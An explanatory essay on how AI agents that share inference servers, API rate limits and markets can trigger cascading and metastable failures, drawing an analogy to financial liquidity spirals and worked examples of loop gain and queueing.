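# Cascading failures among AI agents that share compute, APIs and markets

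## What AI agents share and how a local problem becomes a general one

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, calls tools and continues over many steps with little human input. Developers use agents to write and test code, and some investment firms let them trade. Agents with different owners can affect one another without ever exchanging a message, because they use the same computers, web services and markets. A shared resource is anything with finite capacity that many agents use at once. When it runs short, each agent adjusts to stay within its own limits, which can leave less for the others.

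Language models read and write text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. An inference server is a computer, usually with many graphics processors, that runs a trained model and returns its output. Most agents reach such a server through an API (application programming interface), a set of rules that one program follows to request a service from another. The agents' owners pay the provider by the token. A rate limit caps the number of requests or tokens a customer may send in a given period.

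### One coding agent at work

For an idea of what an agent does all day, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *TraceLab*, collected the logs of 4,265 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI, for their own research work. A session is one agent task, made of many model calls with tool use between them. (In these logs a session can hold several requests from the user, though the median session holds one.)

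Suppose the user asks the agent to repair a failing test. The agent's program sends that request to the provider's API, together with descriptions of the available tools and the session's existing contents. The model first replies with an instruction to run the test. The program runs it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, then adds the error message to the text and sends everything back to the inference server. The next replies may instruct the program to read a file, then search the web, then make an edit, then run the test again. In the TraceLab logs, a request took an average of 8.8 model calls, 10.8 tool calls and 4.3 minutes. A few long jobs raise these averages. The median request needed only two tool calls, while one in a hundred needed 113 or more.

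*CacheWise* (2026) describes this kind of work as a closed loop, in which one user request sets off a chain of model calls and tool calls. An agent that waits for each reply before sending the next call slows down when the server does, which limits the load it adds.

The model keeps no memory between calls, so the program sends the whole history every time. Servers avoid most of the repeated work with a prefix cache, which stores the work already done on a session's earlier text. Zhu and colleagues found that in the median call, the server took about 119,000 tokens from the cache, processed 875 new ones and wrote 214. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a smaller set of logs, where cache reads made up 94.75% of all tokens and grew over long sessions from about 70,000 to 372,000 tokens a turn.

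This makes cache memory a shared resource too, and servers evict the text of idle sessions from it. In the TraceLab logs, the cache supplied 95.7% of input tokens, but misses still forced servers to process 3.8 times as many tokens as the new text contained. Most misses came after the user had stopped to read, think or type.

An agent uses tools and computing environments as well as a model. Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, ran ten kinds of agent and found that in five of them, tools and their environments accounted for at least as much of the waiting time as the model. The memory of a single sandbox peaked at 28 gigabytes. In production logs, some sessions held memory for minutes or hours while idle. The logs of one search application contained 373,678 queries, and queries that occurred more than once made up 67.3% of the calls. Agents working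 for different people evidently rely on the same outside services, often with the same query, so a slowdown at one search provider affects them all.

### Hard constraints and what an agent can do about them

A hard constraint is a limit an agent may not exceed. The clearest examples are in model providers' published rules. Anthropic's customer guide, *Rate limits*, sets three caps per minute for each class of model, on requests, input tokens and output tokens. For Claude Opus 5.5, the standard caps start at 4,000 requests, 2 million input tokens and 400,000 output tokens. The allowance refills continuously up to its ceiling (a "token bucket"), so a short burst can exhaust it even when the total for the minute is modest. An agent that exceeds a cap receives error 429, usually with a time to wait before retrying. Customers also have a monthly spending cap, between $500 and $200,000 on the standard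 tiers. Once a customer reaches it, agents receive the same error without a waiting time, and retries fail until the next month begins or the customer obtains a higher cap.

These caps apply to the whole organization, not to each agent, so a runaway job in one team can stop another team's work. For this reason, Anthropic lets customers set lower limits for parts of their organization.

Cached tokens do not count towards Anthropic's input cap, so the number of steps agents can run each minute depends on whether their histories are cached. If a typical step matches the TraceLab medians and the history is cached, the output cap for Opus 5.5 is reached first, at roughly 1,870 steps a minute (400,000 divided by 214). If the cached text has expired, each step sends about 120,000 tokens that do count, and the input cap allows only about 17 steps a minute. These figures are rough because the medians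 mix two products and many models, and an agent's history counts towards the cap only on its first step after a pause. But if a pause has emptied the caches of all a company's agents, all their histories count when they resume.

Staying within the limits does not guarantee service either. Anthropic describes its caps as maximums and promises no minimum. OpenAI returns a 429 error when a customer's traffic rises too quickly, even if it stays within the caps, and a 503 error when the model itself is overloaded, which affects everyone who uses it.

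| Hard constraint | What it caps | Usual adjustments at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | Requests or tokens per minute | Wait, retry, switch provider |
| Token or spending budget | Tokens or money for a task or a month | Shorten the text, use a cheaper model, stop |
| Context window | Text the model can take in at once | Summarize the history and continue from the summary |
| Deadline | Time until the result loses its value | Retry sooner, switch provider, give up |
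| Margin requirement | Borrowing: the trader must pay for part of a position with its own capital | Add capital or sell |
| Loss limit | The loss a trader may run up | Sell |

So an agent has only a few local adjustments available. It can retry, wait, switch provider, cut back or sell. Waiting and cutting back usually relieve the shared resource. A retry adds a request to a server that may already have too many. Retrying too quickly can also hurt the agent itself, because OpenAI counts unsuccessful requests towards the per-minute limit. Switching to another provider when the first one fails, known as failover, moves the load to servers that other agents already use. A sale lowers the price at which everyone else values the same asset.

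### Four things that go by the name of cascading failure

Writers on agents, networks and markets don't always mean the same thing by "cascading failure". The cases they describe usually begin the same way, with a trigger that first overloads the system, such as a burst of demand, an outage or a fall in prices.

In a common shock, a single event directly affects all the exposed agents at once. For example, when an inference provider goes down, every agent that depends on it stops. The damage may be very wide, but no agent has made matters worse for another, and work resumes when the provider recovers.

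A true cascade spreads through the agents' responses to a problem. If the provider merely slows down, agents may abandon their calls and send them to a second provider. That provider then slows down too, which affects agents that never used the first one. This is a feedback loop, in which scarcity causes adjustments that increase the scarcity. A well-known example from finance is the liquidity spiral, where falling prices force sales that push prices down further.

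A metastable failure is a degraded state that persists after its trigger is gone. A service can stay overloaded even after engineers have repaired the original fault and user demand is no higher than before, for instance because retried requests take up the capacity needed to clear the backlog. A cascade doesn't always leave a metastable failure behind, and a metastable failure can affect a single server without spreading.

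"Cascading failure" can also mean a wrong answer that passes from agent to agent, and *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) uses it in this sense. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) modelled how such an error becomes a false consensus, which can happen without any shared resource running short.

Two questions help to classify real incidents. The first is how much harm would have occurred if every agent had carried on exactly as before after the trigger, with no retries, failover or sales. The harm from a common shock would be the same, while a cascade would shrink or vanish. The second is whether the system recovers without help once the trigger is gone. If it does, there was no metastable failure. Many incidents will be mixtures. For example, an outage may stop a thousand agents at once, and their simultaneous return may start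 a cascade. Cascades and metastable failures depend on how agents respond to scarcity, unlike common shocks, which matter to them mostly as triggers.

### Who raised the concern, and on what evidence

The most cited statement of the general worry is *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), by more than forty researchers. It argues that developers test AI systems in isolation although the systems will soon interact, and that safety in isolation does not ensure safety in a group. It describes three failure modes. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to cooperate. In conflict, agents with different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for some of them without being worse for the rest, as when they exhaust a shared resource. In collusion, agents cooperate in ways that are undesirable, as competitors in a market might.

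An overloaded server fits these categories awkwardly. When agents crowd each other out on a shared server or under a shared rate limit, the failure counts as miscoordination if they belong to one company and as conflict if they belong to rivals, though the mechanics are nearly the same. Two of the seven risk factors that Hammond and colleagues add are more useful here. Under "network effects" they point out that many agents run on a small number of similar models and so share weaknesses. Under "destabilising dynamics" they describe feedback loops. Their main example is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, in which the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. They note that later studies concluded that trading algorithms contributed to the crash but did not cause it. They worry that a loop between fast agents leaves people little time to step in, and they suggest enforced pauses as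 one remedy.

Their evidence consists of a classification, past events and earlier research. They ran a few experiments of their own, on driving conventions, the rewriting of news articles and attacks on overseer agents, but none on scarce capacity. They also concede that research on unstable dynamics has mostly used small, abstract games with simple AI systems. When the Cooperative AI Foundation announced the work in *New Report* in February 2025, it wrote that most of these dynamics had not yet emerged. Agents have become much more common since then. Chang and colleagues studied production logs of 178,799 sessions from a single day.

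*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, December 2025), a study for the Berlin research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, lists 17 risks drawn from the literature and from two invented scenarios, a smart electricity grid and a welfare administration. In one of these risks, "strategic misalignment", agents adapt to a system in ways that are perfectly rational for each of them but reinforce the behaviour they are adapting to. This risk comes from the welfare scenario, in which citizens' agents withhold data to avoid a bad rating and the administration's agents treat the missing data as a reason for suspicion. Similarly, an agent that sends a call twice because a server is slow adds load that can slow the server further.

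Darius and colleagues also borrow a distinction from an older typology of emergent behaviour. A system tends to settle when it sends its parts both reinforcing and inhibiting signals, but tends to run away, as in a nuclear chain reaction, when it sends only one sort. For a shared server, the corresponding question is whether agents send fewer or more requests after being refused.

Darius and colleagues cite one experiment specifically on shared resources, a simulation called GovSim in which language models had to keep a common stock from running out. Only the most advanced of the fifteen models ever succeeded, and the best did so in fewer than 54% of runs. Those models, which included GPT-4o, are now old, so the figure is weak evidence about current agents. Darius and colleagues do not address prevention, and they call their coverage of domains incomplete. In *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*,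 Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025) make the related argument that models can fail collectively even when each complies with its rules. They describe their taxonomy as conceptual and preliminary.

None of these works measures a cascade. They don't record load, delay or refused requests before and after a trigger, or estimate how much extra scarcity the agents' responses caused. Most shortages probably pass, because agents in a closed loop slow down when the server does, rate limits hold back the heaviest users, and an agent that waits its turn does no harm. A general claim that interacting agents are dangerous is therefore not very informative unless it specifies the conditions under which individually reasonable adjustments add up to a breakdown.

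## How a liquidity spiral works in financial markets

Economists have worked out fairly precisely when sensible decisions by individual traders together cause a financial market to break down. Brunnermeier and Pedersen's *Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity* (2009) contains the standard model of the liquidity spiral, in which forced sales lead to more forced sales. The model is easier to follow after a small example with a single borrower.

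### One fund that has to sell

A trader's equity is their own capital, and their leverage is the ratio of their assets to their equity. Suppose a fund has $100 of assets and $10 of equity, so it owes its lenders $90 and its leverage is ten. The lenders allow no more leverage than that, so the fund must cover at least 10% of the value of its assets with its own capital, a requirement called the margin. Suppose also that each $1 of assets the fund sells lowers their price by 0.05%.

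Now the price falls by 1%. The assets are worth $99, the debt is still $90, and the equity is down to $9. At leverage of ten, $9 of equity supports only $90 of assets, so the fund sells $9 worth and repays part of its debt. The sale lowers the price by another 0.45%, which reduces the equity again and forces another, smaller sale. Each fall is about 0.45 times the one before, so the total fall approaches 1% ÷ (1 − 0.45), or about 1.8%. This is a loss spiral, in which losses on a trader's existing holdings force sales that cause more losses.

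The factor of 0.45 is the loop gain, the further scarcity that one unit of scarcity causes after one round of adjustments. The falls shrink and the process dies out by itself only if the gain is below one. The gain rises with leverage, the size of the holding, the effect of each sale on the price and the number of funds in the same position. The same $100 portfolio would have a gain of one at leverage of 21. If a second, identical fund holds the same asset, each sells $9, the price falls by 0.9%, and the total fall approaches 10%. Neither fund has borrowed more than before, and neither has any reason to account for the losses its sales cause the other.

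Lenders may also react to the fall. If they now allow leverage of only eight, which means a margin of 12.5%, the fund has to sell three times as much.

| After a 1% fall in price | Leverage limit stays at ten | Lenders cut the limit to eight |
|---|---|---|
| Equity left | $9 | $9 |
| Assets that this equity supports | $90 | $72 |
| Forced sale | $9 | $27 |
| Further fall in price | 0.45% | 1.35% |

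With the lower limit, the second fall is larger than the first. This is the start of a margin spiral, in which falling prices lead lenders to raise margins, and higher margins force sales that lower prices again.

These first-order calculations keep the price effect of each dollar sold constant and ignore that a fund loses less from each price fall as it shrinks. If the fund's holdings shrink with each sale, the total price fall with a constant limit is about 1.75% instead of 1.8%. The correction matters more after the limit is cut to eight. If the lenders stop there, the next forced sale is only about $7 and the total fall levels off near 2.8%. A margin spiral continues only if lenders keep raising margins as the price falls.

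The example assumes that when an asset becomes cheap, nobody steps in to buy it and lenders tighten their terms. Both assumptions look odd, and Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model shows when they hold.

### Customers, speculators and financiers

Assets in the model pay off at a final date. An asset's fundamental value at any given time is the payoff a fully informed person would expect. Three groups take part in the market.

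Customers trade to reduce their risks. Each learns that they will receive or owe a certain number of shares at the end, and these amounts cancel out across all customers. If everyone came to the market together, they would trade with one another at the fundamental value. But they may arrive one after another, with sellers coming before buyers.

Speculators, such as dealers and hedge funds, buy from the early sellers, hold the shares for a while and sell them to the late buyers. They care only about expected profit, and they trade partly with borrowed money. The model centers on their capital constraint, under which the number of shares held times the margin per share, summed over all assets, may not exceed the speculators' capital.

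Financiers lend to the speculators and can change the required margin every period. They set it high enough that a speculator's loss in the next period has only a small chance, such as 1%, of exceeding it.

It is now clear why a cheap asset may find no buyer. The customers who would want it have not arrived, the speculators have no capital left, and the customers already in the market dislike risk and keep more of it only at a lower price. Brunnermeier and Pedersen show that in equilibrium

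|Λ| = m(φ − 1).

Here Λ is the price minus the fundamental value, so |Λ| measures illiquidity in dollars per share. The margin per share is m, and φ is the shadow value of capital, which is what one more dollar would be worth to a speculator. When capital is plentiful, φ equals one and prices equal fundamental values. If φ is 1.2, an extra dollar would earn 20 cents, so an asset with a $10 margin trades $2 away from its fundamental value and an asset with a $30 margin trades $6 away. Speculators put their capital wherever it earns the most per dollar of margin, until the return is the same 20% on every asset they trade.

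The margin differs between assets, but φ is the same for all of them, so a loss in one market makes speculators' capital scarcer everywhere they trade. An asset can become hard to sell even though nothing about it has changed, and the effect is largest for assets with high margins. Some direct evidence comes from the New York Stock Exchange, where firms called specialists each had the job of keeping a market going in particular stocks. Brunnermeier and Pedersen cite a study by Coughenour and Saad which found that the liquidity of stocks with the same specialist moved together more closely, especially when that specialist had little capital.

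### When lenders make things worse

Whether margins rise or fall in a crisis depends on what the financiers know. If they know the fundamental value and can see that the price is low only because buyers are late, they expect the price to recover, and the expected gain protects their loan. The margin on a purchase then falls by a dollar for every dollar of discount. Brunnermeier and Pedersen call such margins stabilizing because speculators can buy more when other buyers are scarce.

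Financiers who see only prices are in a different position. A fall may mean that the asset is worth less, or only that buyers are temporarily missing. If they consider a shortage of buyers unlikely, they treat the whole fall as news about value. And if volatility persists, so that large changes in value tend to follow large changes, they must prepare for bigger losses next time. They therefore raise the margin. In the numerical example that Brunnermeier and Pedersen use, the margin per share is approximately

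m = 2.326 × (10 + 0.3 × |change in price|),

where 2.326 is the number of standard deviations that covers all but the worst 1% of outcomes. With no change in price, the margin is about $23. After a fall of $10 it is about $30, and after a fall of $30 about $44.

Margins can be destabilizing when volatility persists and financiers cannot tell a liquidity shock from a fall in value. Even then, a shortage of buyers raises margins only if it adds to the price movement. If it offsets good news, the price moves less and margins fall. Brunnermeier and Pedersen consider the destabilizing case the realistic one, because lenders mostly base margins on past price movements.

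They also derive how far the price falls for each dollar that speculators lose. When customers are selling and the capital constraint binds, the sensitivity is

∂p/∂η = 1 / [2m/(γσ²) + (∂m/∂p)·x₁ − x₀].

Here η is a gain or loss of capital from another activity, γ is the customers' aversion to risk, and σ is the volatility they expect. Speculators held x₀ shares before and hold x₁ now. With only the term 2m/(γσ²), there would be no spiral. Speculators who lost a dollar would sell 1/m shares, and the price would fall just enough for customers to buy them.

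The other two terms in the denominator describe the spirals. The margin spiral occurs when a lower price raises the margin, so that ∂m/∂p is negative, and the increase applies to all x₁ shares. The loss spiral comes from x₀, the shares speculators already held, because they lose a dollar on each one for every dollar the price falls. Both terms shrink the denominator, which makes the price more sensitive.

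The loop gain is the combined size of these two terms, divided by 2m/(γσ²). As in the fund example, the first effect is multiplied by 1/(1 − gain). If each spiral has a gain of 0.4, either one alone multiplies the first effect by about 1.7, but both together multiply it by five. Measures that weaken only one of the spirals can therefore greatly reduce the total effect.

A liquidity spiral does not start while speculators have capital to spare. The price then equals the fundamental value, and a small loss of capital does not move it. Speculators who know they may run short of capital later keep some in reserve, which makes markets a little less liquid even in calm times.

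### Two prices for the same asset

A market is fragile when a very small change can cause a large price jump. In the numerical example, the price was $130 and the fundamental value dropped to $120. The early customers want to sell 30 shares at that price. Speculators have $900 of capital and no shares yet, so there is no loss spiral.

At $120 the margin is about $30, so $900 supports about 30 shares and the market can settle there. With the same fundamental value, customers and capital, it can also settle at about $94, because speculators can afford fewer shares as the price falls. By the paper's formulas, they can carry about 24 shares at $110 and 20 at $100, while customers still want to sell about 28 and 25. At $110 the loop gain is about two, so the price cannot settle there. Below about $100, the financiers begin to suspect that buyers are only late, and they ease the margin again. The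 easier margin and the customers' growing reluctance to sell at such low prices stop the fall.

If speculators lose $150 elsewhere, they can carry only 25 shares at $120, and the low-price equilibrium is the only one left. At some point as their capital declines, losing one more cent must remove the high-price equilibrium and drop the price to the low one. The price stays at $120 until that point, so someone watching only the price would have no warning.

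Fragility can also arise when financiers are perfectly informed, because the loss spiral alone is enough to cause it if speculators start with large enough holdings and customers are selling the same asset. The model does not determine which of two possible prices the market will settle at. It is also less useful for predicting how long the trouble lasts, because it assumes that the remaining customers arrive in the next period and bring the price back to its fundamental value.

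### October 1987 and Long-Term Capital Management

The loop is harder to find in real crises than to derive, because prices also fall and lenders also raise margins when bad news hits everyone at once. Brunnermeier and Pedersen suggest looking for traders who lose capital for a reason unrelated to the assets, such as the closure of a trading desk or a loss in another market. If liquidity then worsens and margins rise, news about the assets is not the cause.

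The crash of October 1987 is a less clean test. Nygaard's *Federal Reserve's Response to the 1987 Market Crash* (2020) reports that the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 10% in the week to Friday 16 October and another 20% the following Monday. That month, the margin on a futures contract tied to the index (an agreement to trade at a fixed price on a later date) rose from $5,000 to $15,000. A trader with enough capital for three contracts before the increase could now keep only one.

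Brunnermeier and Pedersen also give figures for the firms that were supposed to keep buying. By Monday evening, thirteen of the New York Stock Exchange's specialist units had no buying power left. One New York City bank raised margins for some borrowers from 20% to 25%, and another raised them from 25% to 30% for all specialists. At least twelve dealers outside the exchanges stopped operating.

These figures show that losses used up dealers' capital and that lenders tightened their terms, so both links of the loop existed, but they do not show how much of the crash the loop caused. Futures margins rose mostly in the days after the Monday, so they may have worsened the aftermath but can hardly explain the largest fall. Nygaard lists several other possible causes, including an unexpectedly large trade deficit and portfolio insurance, a strategy of selling automatically as prices fall. *Stock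 Market Crashes*, an article published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston in 1993, attributes much of the crash to slow reporting of share prices. Out-of-date share prices made futures look strangely cheap, and traders took the gap as a signal to sell. That is also a feedback loop, but it does not involve margins. The article concludes that the causes of the crash cannot be disentangled.

The Federal Reserve acted as though it feared a margin spiral. According to Federal Reserve History's *Stock Market Crash of 1987*, it publicly promised to supply liquidity and privately encouraged banks to keep lending on their usual terms. Under the model, this remedy makes sense if a central bank can tell a shortage of buyers from a fall in value better than lenders can. Because the Federal Reserve intervened, nobody saw how far margins would have risen otherwise.

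Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was a hedge fund that bet mainly on price differences between similar bonds. It had about $4.8 billion in equity at the start of 1998, according to *Hedge Funds and the Collapse of Long-Term Capital Management*. On 17 August Russia defaulted on some of its government bonds, and investors worldwide moved to safer assets. Four days later LTCM lost $550 million in one day, and in September fourteen banks took it over.

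LTCM had prepared for a margin spiral. It had estimated that in a severe crisis, margins on the highest-rated commercial mortgages would rise from 2% to 10%, which would force a trader with no spare capital to sell four fifths of its holding. LTCM therefore negotiated loans with margins fixed for several weeks. But firms with similar strategies had to meet higher margins, and Brunnermeier and Pedersen attribute LTCM's failure to an escalating spiral that its precautions could not stop. If they are right, the fixed terms kept LTCM's own lenders from raising its margins but did not protect it from other firms' forced sales, which lowered the value of its holdings.

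The Russian default was tiny compared with the world's financial markets, so something must have amplified it. Margins could have done so, but the economist Krishnamurthy describes another possible mechanism. An unusual shock to untested financial products leaves investors unsure what risks they face, so they withdraw. Prices then fall and funding becomes scarce without a single margin call. The default was also news about the risk of lending in general, so it was partly a common shock. In slides on their model, Brunnermeier and Pedersen note that the investment bank Salomon closed its proprietary trading (trading with its own money). Their test requires this sort of capital loss, but its effect is hard to separate from the default's. The episode is good evidence of amplification, but weaker evidence that the margin loop produced it.

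### The quantitative funds in August 2007

The closest case to a clean test involved funds that choose stocks by computer model. They buy some stocks and short others, which means selling borrowed shares to profit if the price falls. The two sides are about equal, so a general rise or fall in the market should barely affect the funds. By mid-2007 such funds had about $300–400 billion in long and short positions, according to estimates in Pedersen's *When Everyone Runs for the Exit* (2009).

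Because the funds' records are confidential, Khandani and Lo simulated a simple strategy of the same kind in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (2007). Each day the strategy buys the stocks that did worse than average the day before and sells short those that did better. At 8:1 leverage, it lost 4.64% on Tuesday 7 August, 11.33% on Wednesday and 11.43% on Thursday, then gained 23.67% on Friday. An investor who held on all week would have lost under 2%, but many funds had cut their positions by Thursday and missed part of the recovery.

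Pedersen tracked a different strategy minute by minute and found the same pattern. The strategy lost about 25% in four days, although its returns would normally vary by only about 6% in a year, and then recovered much of the loss. On the Tuesday it lost money in 90% of all ten-minute intervals, a sign of steady selling. Some banks that lend to hedge funds estimated that the funds cut their positions roughly in half.

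The rebound makes it unlikely that the stocks had lost their value. News about the whole economy is equally unlikely to have caused the first losses, because the S&P 500 and an index of foreign shares both rose on the Tuesday and Wednesday. Sales must have moved the prices. Khandani and Lo suggest that a large fund or bank quickly liquidated a stock portfolio, perhaps to meet margin calls on its mortgage investments. Funds with similar holdings then lost money and reduced their own positions, some because they had exceeded risk or borrowing limits. If the first seller's losses did come from mortgages, they had little to do with the stocks it sold, as the clean test requires.

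A comparison with 1998 supports this account. The same simulated strategy was almost unaffected in August 1998. By 2007 far more money was following such strategies, and the simulated return before borrowing had fallen from 0.57% a day to 0.13%. A fund would have needed leverage of about nine to earn what leverage of two had earned in 1998. More money in the same stocks and more borrowing both raise the loop gain.

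In a sequel, Khandani and Lo (2008) used records of individual trades and found signs of two bursts of forced selling, one on the morning of 1 August and a longer one on 6 August, from the opening until about 1 p.m. They also simulated a market maker who, every five minutes, bought stocks that had just fallen and sold those that had just risen. This trader typically gained about 0.05% per trade in late July but lost 0.19% on 8 August. Khandani and Lo conclude that many real market makers probably withdrew around that day, leaving fewer buyers when the funds most needed them. A simulated portfolio of the same kind, set up on 8 or 9 August and held for five days, earned more than 8% without extra borrowing. This fits the model, which predicts a high reward for anyone with spare capital when φ is well above one.

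There is strong evidence that sales pushed prices away from value, but weaker evidence about why the later sellers sold. One very large seller could have caused a fall and a rebound even if nobody else reacted. The growing losses on Wednesday and Thursday and the estimate that positions halved suggest that many funds sold. But Khandani and Lo also consider it possible that several managers separately decided in early August to borrow less because of bad news about credit. In that case, the first sales would have been a response to a common shock, and the loop would have begun only with the losses that followed.

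Traders may also sell without being forced to. In one of Pedersen's examples, two traders each hold eight shares priced at $116, and every share sold lowers the price by $1. If one trader has to sell everything, the price falls to $108. If the other expects this, it can profit by selling at the same time and buying back later. The price then falls to $100 before it recovers, so the trader in trouble gets less for the same shares. This price path resembles that of August 2007, even though the second trader has not reached any limit.

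Telling these explanations apart requires knowing which funds sold, when, and whether a margin call or a loss limit came first. Only the funds and their lenders have that information. Khandani and Lo call their own inferences "indirect, tentative, and speculative".

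## Translating the spiral to compute, APIs and budgets

An agent that runs short of computing capacity may retry or start over, which can use up capacity that other agents need, much as a trader's forced sale uses up liquidity that other traders need. No published model seems to apply the liquidity spiral to agents that share compute, so the translation below is a proposal.

Two related papers deal with money but not server capacity. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) draws on research into liquidity spirals to study what happens when millions of people use investment agents built on the same few models. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) simulates bank runs among language-model agents. The bank failed in 77% of cases on average, but in only 26% when the agents could form coalitions. A third paper, *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026), treats tokens as an economic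 resource, but it mainly concerns producing good output within a tight computing budget.

Three studies from November 2026 describe servers that stay overloaded after a burst of agent traffic: *When Cache Pressure Becomes a Trap* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues), *Bursts That Outlast Themselves* (Huang and Liu) and *Inside the Trap* (Valse and Jannesari). Their models contain feedback loops but no borrowers, lenders or margins.

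*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a general description that fits both sides: metastable failures come from components that each settle down on their own but upset one another when connected. For example, a client program retries to recover from a lost request, and a server answers everything in its queue. Together they can keep the server busy with requests it has already answered.

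### A table of counterparts

| In a liquidity spiral | Among agents that share compute |
|---|---|
| Trader's capital | Agent's remaining budget of tokens, money or time |
| Margin: the capital needed to hold one share | Resource cost of one unit of useful work, such as the tokens a server must process for each step |
| Capital constraint: shares × margin ≤ capital | Steps × cost per step ≤ remaining budget |
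| Market illiquidity: the gap between price and fundamental value | Latency (the delay before a reply) or price, compared with its normal level |
| Forced sale | Retry, recomputation or rerouting |
| Speculators' spare capital | Servers' spare capacity |

The closest parallel to a margin spiral occurs when too many sessions compete for a server's cache memory. In Valse and Jannesari's test workload, the server must process 551 new tokens for a step whose earlier text is in the prefix cache, but about 11,100 if that text has been lost. Competition for memory can therefore increase the work per step about twentyfold. The extra work slows the server, so more sessions overlap and competition for the same memory increases.

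A provider can also make each step use up more of a user's budget. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* reports that heavy users of Anthropic's Claude were reaching five-hour usage limits in 20 minutes. Anthropic told subscribers that sessions would use up their limits faster at peak hours. This kind of change leaves the server's work per step the same but makes users take fewer steps, which reduces the load on the server. Higher margin requirements have the opposite effect in a market. So an increase in the budget each step uses is destabilizing only if the server also has to do more work per step.

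### When a disturbance grows

Suppose a fault adds x seconds of delay to every call on a shared server. Each agent responds by sending a extra requests per second for every second of added delay. If there are N agents, together they send N × a × x more requests per second. Each additional request per second adds b seconds to everyone's delay, so after one round of adjustments the further delay is N × a × b × x. The loop gain is therefore

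g = N × a × b,

or the number of agents, times each agent's added load per unit of congestion, times the congestion per unit of load.

As with the fund's forced sales, the effects of successive rounds add up to

x + gx + g²x + … = x / (1 − g)

for g below one. Brunnermeier and Pedersen expand their own formula into the same kind of series, in which each term stands for one trip around the loop. At a gain of one or more, the total has no limit.

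In an example with invented numbers, two hundred agents share a server. Each sends 0.02 more requests per second for every extra second of delay, and each additional request per second adds 0.1 seconds to every call.

| Agents | Loop gain | Total delay after a fault that adds 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.4 | 5 seconds |
| 400 | 0.8 | 15 seconds |
| 500 | 1.0 | No limit |

Doubling the number of agents from 200 to 400 triples the delay, although no agent has changed its settings.

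The example keeps a and b constant, but b rises steeply as a server fills up. In the standard model of a queue with random arrivals, a request spends an average of 1/(capacity − load) seconds at the server. If the server can handle 10 requests per second and receives 5, a request takes 0.2 seconds on average, and one more request per second adds 0.05 seconds. If it receives 8, one more request per second adds 0.5 seconds. The same agents with the same retry settings may therefore have a gain well below one in quiet hours and above one in busy hours.

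The agents' response, a, depends on how much slack they have. *Suffocating Fire Sales* (Detering, Meyer-Brandis and colleagues, 2021) models financial institutions that sell more of their holdings the larger their loss is relative to their capital. Similarly, an agent with an hour to spare may ignore a ten-second delay, while an agent whose calls time out after ten seconds will retry. A small delay may then fade because no agent reacts to it, while a larger one grows. Detering and colleagues also find that diversification makes fire sales worse if it makes portfolios more alike, except when institutions have plenty of capital. The counterpart would be agents with little time to spare that all spread their calls over the same providers.

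Agents that send fewer requests when the server slows down have a negative a. Suppose half of the 200 agents in the example each send 0.01 fewer requests per second for every second of delay. The gain then falls from 0.4 to 0.1, because the load they withdraw offsets half of what the others add. If all 200 do this, the gain is −0.2 and the 3-second fault ends up adding only 2.5 seconds of delay.

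Agents can also slow down too much. If the gain is below −1, each correction is larger than the one before, and the load swings between too high and too low. Internet traffic-control rules are designed to avoid both extremes. Farahbakhsh and colleagues studied an incident at a large gaming platform where a metastable failure appeared as oscillation rather than steady overload.

### When a degraded state sustains itself

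The loop gain shows whether a small disturbance grows, but not whether a server recovers from a large one. Recovery depends on two capacities. A server's healthy capacity is the rate at which it completes work under normal conditions. Its stressed capacity is the lower rate it manages when it has to repeat lost work or answer requests that nobody is waiting for any more. A degraded state can sustain itself when

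stressed capacity < demand < healthy capacity.

If demand exceeded the healthy capacity, the server would be overloaded even without a trigger. The backlog would drain by itself if demand were below the stressed capacity.

In another invented example, a server completes 100 tasks an hour when healthy and 40 when stressed. Each hour 70 new tasks arrive, so it normally keeps up. Then a burst of extra tasks fills its cache memory, and its capacity drops to 40. When the burst ends, demand returns to 70, but the backlog now grows by 30 tasks an hour. Reducing demand to 50 only slows that growth to 10 an hour. At a demand of 30, a backlog of 60 tasks would clear in six hours, or sooner if the server regained some capacity on the way. If normal demand had been 35, the server would have recovered from the burst without help.

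The idea of such stuck states comes from research on large computer systems, where *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (2021) introduced a general framework for them. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a database that can answer 300 requests per second. With a cache that answers 90% of requests, the service can handle 3,000 per second. If the cache fails, the database may face ten times the load it can carry.

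Huang and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a loop can sustain itself: it can increase the load, as retries do, or reduce the capacity. They prove that a system cannot get stuck if its normal load is below

normal capacity ÷ (largest increase in load × largest loss of capacity),

with both changes expressed as factors. If retries can at most double the load and stress can at most halve the capacity, the safe load is a quarter of normal capacity. Operators usually run their systems above the safe load, because leaving so much capacity idle is expensive.

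Lu and colleagues show how a server moves from one state to the other. In their model, the number of active sessions N changes at the rate

dN/dt = λ − D(N),

where λ is the rate at which new sessions arrive and D(N) is the rate at which the server completes them. At first D rises with N, because more sessions keep the server busier. It then peaks and falls as sessions push one another's text out of the cache, until it approaches a low rate at which the server recomputes most of the text.

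If λ lies between the low rate and the peak, arrivals and completions balance at two values of N. At the smaller value, the server is healthy and small disturbances die out. The larger value is a tipping point, beyond which sessions arrive faster than the server completes them, so their number keeps growing even after the burst ends. Higher demand brings the two values closer together, so a smaller burst can push the server past the tipping point.

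This resembles Brunnermeier and Pedersen's example in which the same asset can have two prices. Their market settles at the lower price, though, while the server's backlog keeps growing until demand falls or somebody steps in. In both models, a system whose gain is below one for small disturbances can absorb them but still get stuck after a large disturbance.

A stuck state requires a gap between the two capacities. Huang and Liu tested this by switching off the prefix cache, so that every step took more compute from the start, and lowering demand to match. After a burst, the backlog shrank again, though slowly in some runs, because the server had no cache savings to lose.

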